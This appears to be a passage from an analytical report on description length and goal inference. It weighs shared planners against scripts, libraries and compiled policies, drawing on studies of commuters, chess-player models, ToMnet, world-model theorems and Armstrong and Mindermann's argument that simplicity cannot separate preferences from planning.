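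ROTE's first prediction is slow because the language model has to write the programs. After that, ROTE only runs them, while direct prompting and AutoToM need new text from a language model at every step. ROTE's running time therefore grew orders of magnitude more slowly over long forecasts, an advantage that description length doesn't measure.

Jha and colleagues also recruited 25 people to watch 20 steps and predict the next five. They report that ROTE matched their accuracy in predicting human players and did not differ significantly from them on the hand-written agents, though a sample of 25 could miss a real difference. The people had watched three extra runs of each agent beforehand. Results varied more on individual tasks. ROTE did better on repetitive behavior such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", but people were much better at predicting someone who was moving all the pink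 blocks to a corner. People were also better at predicting a clockwise patrol, so whether the behavior has a goal doesn't explain the whole difference.

### Tests that suit scripts

Ten state machines produced the first set of data, and ROTE prompted the language model to look for state machines. ROTE's success on this data shows that it can recover scripts when they exist, but provides little evidence of how often they exist. The human data has the same bias, since the players were acting out those ten behaviors instead of pursuing their own goals.

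The comparison with inverse planning is also weak. AutoToM scored zero in all three tests with two of the three language models. Random guessing in the grid would be right a sixth of the time, so AutoToM probably produced no usable answers with those models. With the third, it scored at about chance level on both people and household agents. The study doesn't include a planner built for the grid and given the map and a list of possible targets, which would be a much stronger rival.

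*Partnr* is the best evidence for scripts, because nobody wrote its agents as state machines. But ROTE had to predict only the type of tool, not which object the agent would use it on. One program in the paper explores if exploring is available, otherwise picks something up, otherwise puts something down, and otherwise waits. It contains no information about which chore the agent is doing.

Results also depended on how strictly the programs had to follow the state-machine form. In *Partnr*, with ROTE's main language model, the strict version was right 44.0% of the time and the loose version 53.7%. Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit such settings better. With Llama 3.1, the strict version did better, at 51.0% to 43.9%, although the gap was within the uncertainty on both figures.

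### Scripts that call a planner

Three of the ten hand-written agents don't fit the contrast between scripts and planners, because each is a state machine that plans its paths with A\* search. A\* is a standard shortest-path algorithm that first explores the routes with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance left. One agent collects blue blocks in pairs, and another carries a green block to an empty corner. The third patrols the four corners but avoids colored blocks, so it keeps leaving the wall and coming back.

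Giving every script its own copy of the search program would repeat it unnecessarily. The town's route-finder is assumed to take 4,640 bits, so three copies would take 13,920. With one shared copy, each script only has to specify when to call the planner and with what target. "Go to the nearest green block, pick it up, go to an empty corner" can be read as a script or as a list of two goals with an action in between. The difference between a set of scripts like this and a shared planner with rather long goal parameters is mostly in how the parts are labeled.

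The total number of bits still depends on whether the planner is included. Listing each agent's 5,000 recorded actions takes about 12,900 bits. The planner adds about 1,550 bits per agent when split among the three agents that search, or 0.31 bits per action. If scripts without search were otherwise equally long and mispredicted about 4% of actions, correcting them would take the same number of bits. Above that error rate, the planner is worth storing even for three agents. It would never be worth storing for a single run of 50 actions, because listing those actions takes only 129 bits.

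The up-and-down patrol gains nothing from the planner. A simple rule about walls describes it without search, although a predictor could also describe it as an agent that wants to reach the top wall, then the bottom wall, then the top again. The best description of all ten agents might well store the planner once and let only some of the scripts use it. ROTE was unlikely to find that description because its instructions called for code that runs quickly, which discourages search. This may partly explain why ROTE did worse than people on tasks like moving the pink blocks.

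### What people expect of each other

People also have to predict many agents, and they seem inclined to expect planning. Most participants in the commuter experiment by Gershman and colleagues expected the agent to take the new shortcut, although people in the virtual maze study often missed the shortcuts available to them. Participants cited habit more readily when explaining the commuter's behavior afterwards. When told that the commuter had kept to the old road, 43% of those who had seen two trips mentioned habit or routine, compared with 57% of those who had seen eight.

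The follow-up about Bob explicitly asked about habit. When Gershman and colleagues repeated it with 33 people and left the word out, the average correlation between the number of trips and the expected chance of sticking to the old road fell from 0.57 to 0.06. People evidently have an idea of habit but don't always use it unprompted, at least when predicting routes.

The virtual maze study may exaggerate how habitual real walkers are. *Understanding Differences in Wayfinding Strategies* (Hegarty, He and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies that use this kind of maze. Participants first follow a fixed tour on a computer screen, then try to find landmarks. Some always follow the tour, some always take shortcuts, and most do both. Telling them to take the shortest path produces more shortcuts, so many who follow the tour could have taken shortcuts. A longer route on a screen also takes no extra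 walking. In a preliminary outdoor study with 27 young adults, people generally took more shortcuts than in the virtual maze.

Hegarty and colleagues add that the familiar route can be the rational choice, since an untried shortcut might be blocked or run through a dangerous area. A planner that accounted for uncertainty and mental effort would then predict the old route without any correction. However, *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies during spatial learning* reports three experiments in a virtual copy of the maze in which Tolman's rats had chosen the direct path. The human participants consistently took worse routes than the best one available, often the one they had learned.

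Participants gave habit much more weight when the subject was door knobs. Gershman and colleagues described a man starting a new job who knows that his office door jams if he turns the knob counter-clockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it on a scale from 0 (definitely counter-clockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average answer was 83 if his knobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned counter-clockwise, so in the second case people leaned slightly toward predicting the mistake.

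Two further experiments varied the man's state of mind. When his home knobs turned counter-clockwise, the average answer was 33 if he was rushing to a meeting and 64 if he hesitated first. Averaged over both kinds of home knob, the answer was 54 when he was preoccupied with the meeting and 67 when he was focused. These expectations partly match how people behave. Hegarty and colleagues cite one study in which people took fewer shortcuts under time pressure and another in which they took fewer under threat of an electric shock, though two other kinds of stress had no effect.

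A planner could use the same information to reduce its corrections. The direction a man's home knobs turn takes one bit per agent to store, and the predictor's input often already includes whether he is in a hurry. One shared rule, "under time pressure, use the stored habit", would then cover everybody. This is an example of a working predictor that stores habits as exceptions to planning, but it doesn't show that such a mixture is the shortest description, because people also have to predict each other quickly and with little data.

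### Habits left over from planning

Defenders of the shared planner can also reply that an agent's goal may predict which habits it will form. Gershman and colleagues describe a common theory in which planning controls behavior early on, and habit takes over as the agent gains experience. With enough practice in a stable environment, habits tend toward the actions that bring the most reward, and a planner would have chosen many of the same actions.

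Everyday habits mostly agree with what people want. In the survey by Rebar and colleagues, 76% of behaviors were in line with the person's intention. Habit started 65% of behaviors, so at least 41% were both intended and started by habit, which is nearly two thirds of those that habit started. Grace Vincent, one of the researchers, makes the same point in AlphaGalileo's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025). The figures are self-reported, though, and people who are already doing something may well say that they meant to do it.

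People in the survey carried out 88% of behaviors habitually, so at least 23% were done habitually even though habit hadn't started them. For example, a person may decide to drive to the shops and then drive there without thinking. In such cases, a planner could predict which routine the person chooses, and a script could predict how they carry it out.

Even outdated habits can fit the reply. Suppose a new street opens in the 400-cell town, and many commuters keep to their old routes. The predictor can store the change to the map in about 10 bits and add one bit per commuter to mark who still follows the old map. For 1,000 commuters this raises the planner's total from about 14,000 bits to 15,050, still less than the 19,000 bits for a thousand 19-bit scripts. (This assumes that the planner's forecasts on the right map need no corrections.)

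The reply works because the commuters formed their habits in the same town. If each had learned to drive in a different town and kept those habits, the predictor would need a separate map of each old town, and each map takes 760 bits, compared with 19 for a script. The door knobs are a milder case because the old environment takes only one bit to describe. The reply also fails when someone else chose the routine. People in the virtual maze learned a tour that the experimenters had laid out, so no goal of their own explains its turns.

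Even a sensible habit can be hard to predict from a goal if many actions serve the goal equally well. A commuter who lives ten cells west and ten cells south of work has 184,756 equally short routes on a grid with no missing streets. Specifying one takes 17.5 bits and the destination takes another 8.6, for a total of 26.1 bits, which is more than the 19-bit script. If the shared planner also prefers routes with few turns, and the commuter's route has three straight stretches, only 18 candidates remain and the choice takes 4.2 bits. The planner then saves about 6 bits per commuter, so it gives the shorter description when there are about 880 commuters or more. Other habits may not reflect such a simple preference. For example, chess players all want checkmate but still differ in style.

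## The case for shared rules that involve no search

Unlike a file of separate scripts, the shared planner is common to all the agents, and it searches. The break-even formula, N > K / (h − g − r), depends only on the sharing. K can be the length of anything the agents have in common, and g the length of whatever distinguishes one agent from the others.

Shared structure without search comes in two main forms. A library stores common routines once and gives each agent a short index of the ones it uses. A compiled policy turns a situation and a goal directly into an action.

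### A library with an index for each agent

Suppose the thousand commuters in the 400-cell town use only 64 different trips between them. A shared library that lists each trip once as a 19-bit script takes 1,216 bits, and recording which trip each commuter uses takes 6 bits per commuter. The total is 7,216 bits, compared with 19,000 for separate scripts and about 14,000 for the planner. The planner's total would also fall if the trips ended at only a few workplaces. Each further trip adds 19 bits to the library and slightly lengthens the index, so the planner's total would be smaller than the library's beyond about 300 different trips.

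A library can also store pieces of trips, such as "ring road to the third exit", and let each script string them together. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that builds such libraries for computer programs. DreamCoder gets a set of tasks, each defined by a few examples, and works in cycles. It first looks for a program that solves each task. It then looks for code that recurs in the solutions and adds it to the library as a new routine if that reduces the sum

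length of library + total length of all programs rewritten with the library.

Finally, it trains a neural network to predict which routines a new task will need, and this speeds up the next cycle. The sum is the library plus N indexes, one per task instead of one per agent.

DreamCoder built a library of around 20 routines from 109 tasks about lists of numbers. One routine finds the nth largest number in a list, using simpler routines for finding the maximum and for filtering. A program that sorts a list needs 5 function calls with this library and 32 without it.

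Each call takes more bits to specify when the library is larger, because there are more routines to choose from. If the language started with 10 built-in operations, a call would take 3.3 bits at first and 4.9 bits after 20 routines were added. The sorting program would still shrink from about 106 bits to 25, ignoring the bits that specify how the calls fit together. The 81 bits saved on this one task may be fewer than the bits needed to define the new routines, but other tasks use those routines too.

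Common structure can be hard to spot because two programs can do the same thing with different code. DreamCoder therefore compares many ways of rewriting each program. In one example, it represented about 10¹⁴ rewrites in a structure with a million nodes. Two drivers' scripts could likewise look unrelated until someone rewrote them both in terms of the same ring road.

DreamCoder searches heavily while it writes programs, but the finished sorting program doesn't compare possible courses of action. If many programs contained the same route-finder, though, DreamCoder would add it to the library like any other routine, because storing it once would shorten the total length. So a library that compresses well may or may not contain a planner.

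### Solving each problem afresh or learning the answers

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* contrasts two ways a system can choose a good action. A *direct* optimizer works out its answer when the problem arrives, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves. An *amortised* optimizer has already learned a function that maps problems straight to answers. If the function maps a situation and a goal to an action, it is a compiled policy.

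On unfamiliar problems, a direct optimizer with enough computing power can behave very differently than it has before, because it works out each answer from scratch. An amortised optimizer's behavior on such problems depends entirely on how well its function generalizes. Many systems combine the two. AlphaGo, for example, searches with the help of learned functions that suggest moves and judge positions.

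If no streets in the town are missing, a compiled policy with one rule reproduces the planner's forecasts exactly: go north if the destination lies north, otherwise east if it lies east, otherwise south if it lies south, otherwise west. The rule follows the agents' common tie-breaking order, so r is zero. It fits in 100 characters, or 800 bits, while the route-finder takes 4,640. Both need another 8.6 bits per agent for the destination. For 1,000 agents, the rule takes about 9,400 bits in total, the planner about 13,300 and full tables 800,000.

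Nearly all of that saving comes from replacing a table with an address. If the planner takes Kₚ bits and leaves rₚ bits of corrections per agent, and the compiled policy takes K꜀ and leaves r꜀, then their totals are

Kₚ + N·(g + rₚ) and K꜀ + N·(g + r꜀).

The term N·g is the same for a shared planner and a shared compiled policy, so their total lengths differ only in the shared part and the corrections. If a thousand agents compress well into one shared model and a thousand short codes, that is evidence against separate storage. It doesn't establish that the shared model contains a planner, because a compiled policy would give the same result.

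Missing streets make the simple rule less accurate. Suppose a street is missing between two cells in the same row, and a driver is heading for a point straight ahead beyond the gap. The rule predicts that the driver will continue straight, but the planner's tie-breaking order makes it start the detour by turning north at once, even several cells before the gap. The planner must now also store a map, which brings it to 5,400 bits, so the rule can add 4,600 bits of exceptions before it becomes longer than the planner. Exceptions for a few gaps would fit easily. With hundreds of gaps, the detours would start to interfere with each other, and the planner would probably be shorter than the rule with its exceptions.

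### Short codes for chess players

Chess is good for measuring the individual part of a shared description, because websites hold records of millions of games by named players. Maia is a family of nine neural networks, each trained to predict the moves of people at one skill level. The networks make their predictions from the position without searching through later moves.

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, took one of these networks and trained a separate copy further on the games of each of 400 players. They ignored the first ten moves of each game (five by each side) because players often repeat openings. The personal copies predicted their players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best of the original nine networks.

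Improving accuracy took many games from each player. With 5,000 games, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 55.0%, and with 40,000 it rose from 52.8% to 58.0%. With only 1,000 games, it fell from 52.7% to 49.7%, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted the small sample.

Each player received a full copy of the network, so the individual part was formally as long as the shared part, but the experiments suggest that most of each copy was redundant. Starting from random weights instead of Maia's made the results much worse, while the skill level that the starting network came from hardly mattered. The personal versions evidently needed much knowledge that players share.

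What remained was still distinctive. McIlroy-Young and colleagues identified an unknown member of the 400 from 100 games 98% of the time by checking whose network best predicted the moves. Using only moves after the thirtieth, when almost none of the positions had appeared in training, they still succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 0.25% by chance. Using only serious mistakes, they succeeded 98.9% of the time. A planner that assumes everyone plays to win would have to correct its forecast for each of these mistakes, while a shared model with a code for each player can predict some of them.

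Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, made the individual part much shorter by adding a library of shared adjustments to the network. They trained one base network of 15.7 million parameters on 47,864 players, then added 32 sets of small adjustments, with about 5 million parameters in all. Each set can be read as a skill that players share to different degrees. A list of 256 numbers describes each player by setting how much of each skill to mix in at each of eight places in the network. The researchers can add a player by fitting only those 256 numbers.

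The whole scheme takes about 33 million numbers, including the players' codes, while a full copy of the base network for each player would take about 750 billion. The codes still identified the right player out of 47,864 in 94.4% of tests with 100 games. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) began with the opposite design, training a separate copy of a 50-million-number network for each of ten grandmasters. They wanted a system that played well in varied styles, so total size mattered less, though they note that the styles of elite players largely overlap.

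### How many bits is a style worth?

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced both the code and the data needed for each player. They started from Maia-2, a single network that takes a player's rating as an input, and replaced the rating with a code of 128 numbers for each player. They first trained the network together with the codes of 1,100 frequent players, whom they call prototypes, using up to about 2,500 games from each. For a new player, the system finds the most similar prototypes, averages their codes and adjusts the result to fit the new player's games, while the network stays fixed.

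This system, Maia4All, raised accuracy from 51.4% to 53.2% with 20 games per new player. Fine-tuning a whole network had needed about 5,000 games for a comparable gain. With 20 games, keeping the shared network fixed worked slightly better than adjusting it along with the code. But the shared network had already learned much of what was needed, and without the data-rich prototypes, the method improved accuracy by only about half a point.

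Tang and colleagues also report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits per move. Knowing the individual player lowered it from 4.53 to 4.30, or from 2.18 bits per move to 2.10. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so naming one without a model takes nearly 5 bits. Modeling what all players have in common therefore saves more than 2.5 bits per move, compared with less than a tenth of a bit for knowing the individual.

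At 16 bits per number, a code of 128 numbers takes 2,048 bits. Twenty games contain about 800 of the player's moves, and the code saves about 60 bits on them, so it would shorten the description of those games only if it were stored at less than half a bit per number. With 500 games, the saving rises to about 0.1 bits per move, or 2,000 bits over 20,000 moves, which is roughly the size of the code at 16 bits per number. Individual style exists, but it carries little information compared with what chess players have in common.

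All these players also have the same goal, and the code for each one describes a way of playing. A network can therefore hold a short, useful list of numbers for each agent even if none of the numbers is a goal parameter. This weakens the inference from "one shared model plus a short code" to "one planner plus a goal".

The chess results don't rule out planners either. Conventional chess engines search for the best move and aren't designed to match human play, yet in Tang and colleagues' comparison they predict amateurs' moves only about five percentage points less accurately than the original Maia. Other researchers have added search to human move prediction. Training may also have built some search into the networks themselves. Millidge thinks powerful search is difficult in a network with a fixed number of steps, but readers who commented on the essay disputed this.

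### One network for many agents

The design behind these chess models appeared earlier in *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018). The paper trained a neural network called ToMnet to predict what unfamiliar agents would do next from observations of their behavior. One part of ToMnet summarizes an agent's past behavior as a short list of numbers. A second tracks the current episode where that matters, and a third combines both with the present state of the world to predict the agent's behavior. The network's weights store what the agents have in common, and the list stores what is particular to one agent.

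In one experiment, agents moved through 11-by-11-cell mazes with randomly placed walls and four objects. Each agent had its own fixed preferences among the objects and received a small penalty for every step. It planned by value iteration, repeatedly updating each cell's value from its neighbors until the values settled, then moved toward higher values. ToMnet was given observations of an agent in one maze and was tested on predicting its next step and final object in another.

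Rabinowitz and colleagues' network needed only two numbers per agent to make forecasts that broadly matched the agents' behavior. When they plotted those numbers, agents that preferred the same object clustered together, even though the network had not been explicitly trained to represent preferences, so in this case the short code did work like a goal parameter.

The same architecture also predicted agents that don't plan. In another experiment, some agents couldn't see the maze, some could see nearby cells but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. With a penalty on the information in its eight-number codes, ToMnet used only four of the numbers, two for the kind of agent and two for the preferred object. The codes split the memoryless agents into two groups that the researchers hadn't noticed, one following walls on the left and the other on the right.

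Rabinowitz and colleagues chose learned inference partly because explicit methods for working out an agent's goals are slow. Their model, ToMnet, has no built-in planner, but it predicted the behavior of planning agents in mazes that were not in its training data. Later systems use the same design, including *ToMCAT* (2025), which extends it to teams of agents.

### New goals and changed maps

A compiled policy and a planner can produce the same output on all the training data, so telling them apart requires cases outside it. One test gives the predictor an agent whose goal never occurred in training. The other changes the map after training and includes the change in the predictor's input. Both tests use the same logic as the shortcut experiment with commuters, but here the subject is the predictor.

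The results for the town would look like this, if training had taken place with no streets missing:

| What the predictor stores | New destination | Street closed after training |
|---|---|---|
| A table of moves for each destination in training | Fails | Fails |
| The rule "north, then east, then south, then west" | Passes | Fails where the route needs a detour |
| A route-finder and an updated map | Passes | Passes |

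The new-goal test is the weaker of the two. It rules out a table, which has no entry for a new destination, but it doesn't rule out the directional rule, which handles every cell in town without comparing any routes. Passing therefore shows that the predictor uses a general relation between goals and actions, but not that it searches.

Closing a street is a more demanding test, but only if training included no closures of that kind. ToMnet took the maze as an input and trained on many random mazes, so a well-trained compiled policy should succeed in a new random maze. ToMnet's new agents also had preferences over the same four objects. A sharper test might be to train it only on mazes with short detours and then give it one that requires a long detour, or to add a one-way door. The chess studies include neither kind of test, because every player wants to win and the rules never change.

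*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a change can be if training has covered it. In its experiment, agents walk down a corridor to a fork and have to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm. The "up" and "down" controls work normally in one version of the world and are swapped in the other. The agents aren't told which version they are in.

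Agents without memory succeeded 19% of the time, below the 50% they could have achieved by always choosing the same control. Three kinds of agent with memory averaged between 75% and 88%, and a memoryless agent that was told the version succeeded every time. The agents with memory could try one arm, see where it led and turn back if necessary. They all simply choose the action with the highest learned value, although they look like planners adjusting to a changed map. They could handle both versions because they had trained on both.

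A predictor that fails to account for a street closure may still contain a planner, because a route-finder with an out-of-date map will send drivers into the closed street just as a table does. A planner that correctly finds the detour will also predict badly if the drivers keep to their old routes out of habit. The test therefore works best on agents that do replan, with the change stated plainly in the predictor's input.

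### A world model is not yet a planner

There is a theoretical reply to the idea that compiled policies can do without knowledge of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. By a world model they mean an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Their agents can observe the whole environment, and they pursue goals made of up to n steps in sequence. An agent's failure rate δ measures how far its chance of success falls short of the best possible. If δ holds for all such goals, anyone with access to the agent's policy can recover each P with an error of at most

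√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an outcome that occurs half the time and a failure rate of 10%, the bound falls from 0.24 when n is 11 to 0.07 when n is 101, so longer goals require the agent to know more.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals that can't both be met. A competent agent starts on the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its first action reveals which goal that is. Repeating this with different pairs narrows down the probabilities. Richens and colleagues tried a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The errors in the estimates shrank as the agents mastered longer goals, even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so broke the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see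 everything.

The requirement doesn't apply to every agent. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can be optimal even if its policy contains no information about the probabilities. Adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one, because it can require knowing which variables cause which. This is consistent with the changed-map test being harder.

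Yamin and colleagues reach a related result for agents that must work out which of several worlds they are in. If two worlds require different actions at the same point, the memory of any nearly optimal agent must differ between them. If that memory also predicts the value of suitable test goals well enough, it approximately describes each action's local effects. At the fork, a decoder that read the memory of one of their agents mispredicted the next position 17% of the time, compared with 46% for a decoder that ignored the memory. Reading the internal states of memoryless agents gave no such improvement.

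These theorems are about agents that act, but they also bear on prediction. If a predictor accurately forecasts what competent agents with many different goals will do, its forecasts can be used to answer the same questions as the agents' own policies, so the forecasts contain the same information about the world.

None of this requires search. A signpost in every cell of the town could give the right exit for each of the 400 destinations. A visitor could then check whether a street joins two neighboring cells by looking up one of them on the signpost in the other. If the sign points straight there, the street exists. The visitor could draw the complete map by reading enough signs, even though signposts don't compare routes. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their proof shows that the policy contains a world model, not that it uses the model for planning. *An Introduction to World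 Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise notes that even a policy can count as containing a model implicitly.

A compiled policy therefore can't save bits by leaving out the map. If the missing streets follow no pattern, the town's map takes 760 bits, and any predictor that gets every route right has to contain roughly that much information about the streets in some form. The planner adds a 4,640-bit route-finder to the map. The compiled policy instead adds rules that turn the same streets into directions. These rules may be shorter than the route-finder in an orderly town and much longer in a maze.

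## Whether the shortest description must contain a planner and goals

Suppose the town's streets are so complicated that the shortest description of its commuters consists of a route-finder, a map and a thousand addresses. The description doesn't label the route-finder as the commuters' planner or the addresses as their goals, although that interpretation is natural. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that other planners and goals, some of them absurd, fit the same behavior with a description barely longer than the shortest.

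"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes that a machine trying to learn what someone wants already knows the person's whole policy π, so it has nothing left to predict. It only has to split π into a planner p and a reward function R, with p(R) = π. The paper defines "planner" so broadly that every reward function fits every policy, because some planner returns π whatever the reward. Whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its regret (the reward it loses by not following the best policy) at least half of the worst regret possible.

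People usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and find that this preference doesn't remove the ambiguity.

### Three absurd commuters

A commuter drives to the hospital where she works. The sensible pair of planner and reward to describe her driving is a route-finder and the goal of reaching the hospital. Three *degenerate* pairs produce the same turn at every junction.

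The indifferent planner returns her policy whatever the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere. On this account she wants nothing and simply drives that way. The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for the action her policy takes and 0 for any other, so all she wants is to make the turns she makes. The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest reward, and the reward function is the greedy one with its sign flipped, so she always makes the turn she hates most.

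These pairs are short because each can be built by adding a few instructions to the shortest program for any pair that fits her behavior. Running that program's planner on its reward gives π. One more instruction turns π into a planner that returns π for any reward, and another attaches a reward of zero, which completes the indifferent pair. The greedy pair instead needs code that checks whether an action is the one π takes, plus a loop that finds the highest-scoring action. The anti-greedy pair also needs two minus signs. If these additions take at most c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair that fits. For example, forty characters of code would take 320 bits. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language reasonable if c is small.

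A similar trick reverses any pair, including the sensible one. Let −p be the planner that flips the sign of the reward before running p. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, which adds two minus signs to the description. For example, route-finding programs commonly look for the path with the least travel time. Such a program can be read as a commuter who dislikes time on the road and is good at avoiding it, or as one who loves time on the road and always picks the worst route for getting it.

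Counting running time as well as length doesn't help exclude the three pairs, because the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. The other two also run quickly if the planner has access to the reward function's code, since it can then extract the policy and run it directly. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally long would exclude all three, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could get around this by using the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

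The narrower definition of a planner, as a procedure that compares possible courses of action, excludes the indifferent planner. The greedy planner hardly qualifies either, because it compares single actions without considering what they lead to. But a reversed route-finder searches exactly as much as the original, so the definition does not exclude it.

This leaves open how long the sensible pair is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is well above the minimum length, but they call this a conjecture. A sensible pair has to specify how far each of a person's decisions departs from what the person wants. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to state how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because they count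 either nothing or everything as a mistake. Judgments of what is rational also vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of the questions, so choosing one sensible pair seems to take information that the behavior doesn't contain. People have also searched for a very long time for a simple way to separate wants from errors, and they haven't found one.

### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo accepts the degenerate pairs but not the conjecture. He argues that the sensible pair itself might be the shortest way to generate a person's behavior. The degenerate pairs would then be built from it and slightly longer, so a search through programs in order of length would find the sensible pair first. The complexity of human biases doesn't rule this out, because human behavior is complicated too, and what matters is whether some other program generates it in fewer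 bits. The pair contains more information than the behavior, but that doesn't rule it out either, since the same is true of any particular program that produces the behavior.

Kokotajlo also thinks the argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe by applying laws to initial conditions. The same history follows from an empty start and a law that lists everything that happens, or from a start that already contains the whole history and laws that do nothing. Both alternatives are only a few bits longer than the shortest explanation. If that were enough to show that Occam's razor cannot separate goals from planning, it would also show that the razor cannot separate laws from initial conditions, a conclusion most philosophers of science would resist.

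Armstrong answered with an analogy to compressed files. Suppose one file unpacks to a photograph, and another unpacks to the same photograph and a detailed drawing. Unless the drawing follows from the photograph, the file with both must be longer. The photograph stands for the person's behavior and the drawing for a full account of their biases, which only a sensible pair provides. Kokotajlo's hypothesis therefore needs a simple way to compute the biases from the behavior, and nobody has found one. Kokotajlo replied that this argument assumes its conclusion. If the sensible pair is the shortest program for the behavior, that program already includes the account of the biases, with no added length.

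Kokotajlo is right that the paper gives no proof of the conjecture, but he doesn't believe his own hypothesis either. He expects a good theory of the mind to divide behavior into many parts, and expects people to then argue about which parts count as wants.

Armstrong's argument about reversal is stronger than Kokotajlo's objection to it. Kokotajlo objects that one can add a pair of changes that cancel out to any theory, and that Occam's razor still favors the version without them. If each description gets a weight of 2^(−length), ten extra bits do make a version about a thousand times less likely. But the objection only works if one version is clearly the one without the added changes, and whether "least travel time" or "most reward" takes fewer characters depends on the programming language.

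The most important point for description length came from one reader of the exchange, who noted that people can predict behavior without splitting it into a planner and a reward. The split matters for other purposes, such as working out what to do on someone's behalf. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong likewise distinguishes treating people as having preferences to predict them from doing so to satisfy those preferences, and interprets the Occam's razor paper as showing that the two can differ.

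Another reader argued that physics is different because the history of the universe contains many examples of the same laws turning one state into the next, while a person has only one policy. To identify someone's planner, one would have to see it applied to other rewards, which a town full of commuters comes close to showing.

### From one commuter to a thousand

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about one person, and the extension to many agents below is not theirs. Let D be the shortest joint description of the policies of all thousand commuters. To relabel D, we write the greedy planner once and give each commuter a reward of 1 for doing what D predicts. The extra code appears once, so it adds the same few hundred bits for a thousand commuters as for one. The anti-greedy pair and the reversal extend to many agents in the same way.

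The indifferent planner has to change when commuters share it, because a shared planner that ignored its input would give everyone the same policy. Its input must distinguish the commuters, for example by each one's number in a list, and the "goal" then only identifies the commuter.

With many agents, a short description will tend to interpret everyone in the same way, either as competent people who want to get to work or as perverse people who want to stay away from it. Reversing every commuter takes a single change to the shared planner. Reversing only one of the 1,000 takes about 10 more bits to specify which one, and an arbitrary mixture takes up to a thousand. Assuming that one particular commuter wants to get to work therefore favors the same interpretation of all the others by 10 bits, or about a thousand to one, but that assumption has to come from outside the data.

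None of this shows what D contains, because degenerate pairs exist whether or not the shortest description involves planning. With some streets missing, the town's route-finder, map and addresses take about 14,000 bits, and a 320-bit wrapper would raise that to about 14,320. The relabeled description still contains the route-finder and runs it to work out which turns to reward. With no streets missing, the directional rule gives a shorter description, at about 9,400 bits. Relabeling it produces a "planner" and a thousand reward functions but no search for routes.

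The theorem therefore limits what we can call a goal, but it doesn't change the break-even calculation. The route-finder saves the same number of bits whether we call an address a desire, an aversion or an index number. But inferring that the short code the predictor stores for each agent is what the agent wants requires a further assumption about what people want or how they reason. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative.

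Fixing the kind of planner in advance may not be enough either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that when agents discount future rewards non-exponentially, as people seem to, their behavior generally doesn't contain enough information about the reward to identify the best policy for them.

### Agents and devices

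The question of whether a goal makes the description shorter arises even for a single system. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing beliefs and desires to something is a strategy for predicting it, which works for some things and not others. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so its path is easier to predict with Newton's laws. For a thermostat, the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

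They call a description a *device* if it maps inputs directly to outputs, and an *agent* if it names a function that the system optimizes. Let M_d be the probability of the observed outputs averaged over all device descriptions, with simpler ones given more weight if the observer likes, and let M_g be the same for agent descriptions. If the two kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

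Since −log₂ of a probability is a code length, a description that is d bits shorter wins by odds of 2^d to 1.

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a walled grid that contains four balloons. Under a device description, each move depends on the previous move and the kind of cell in front, which makes 24 contexts. Under an agent description, the triangle has one balloon as its goal and takes a best move except for some fraction of errors. The paper gives code lengths in natural logarithms, and this report converts them to bits.

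| Behavior of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29.0 | 54 or 66 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The paper gives two inconsistent figures for the wall-follower as an agent, but the device description is shorter than either. The straight path favors the agent description by odds of about 940 to 1. The change of balloon favors it only because the model allows occasional changes of goal. With one fixed goal, the agent description takes 132.9 bits, which is longer than the device description. For the random walk, both descriptions are longer than a plain list of the moves at 2 bits per move.

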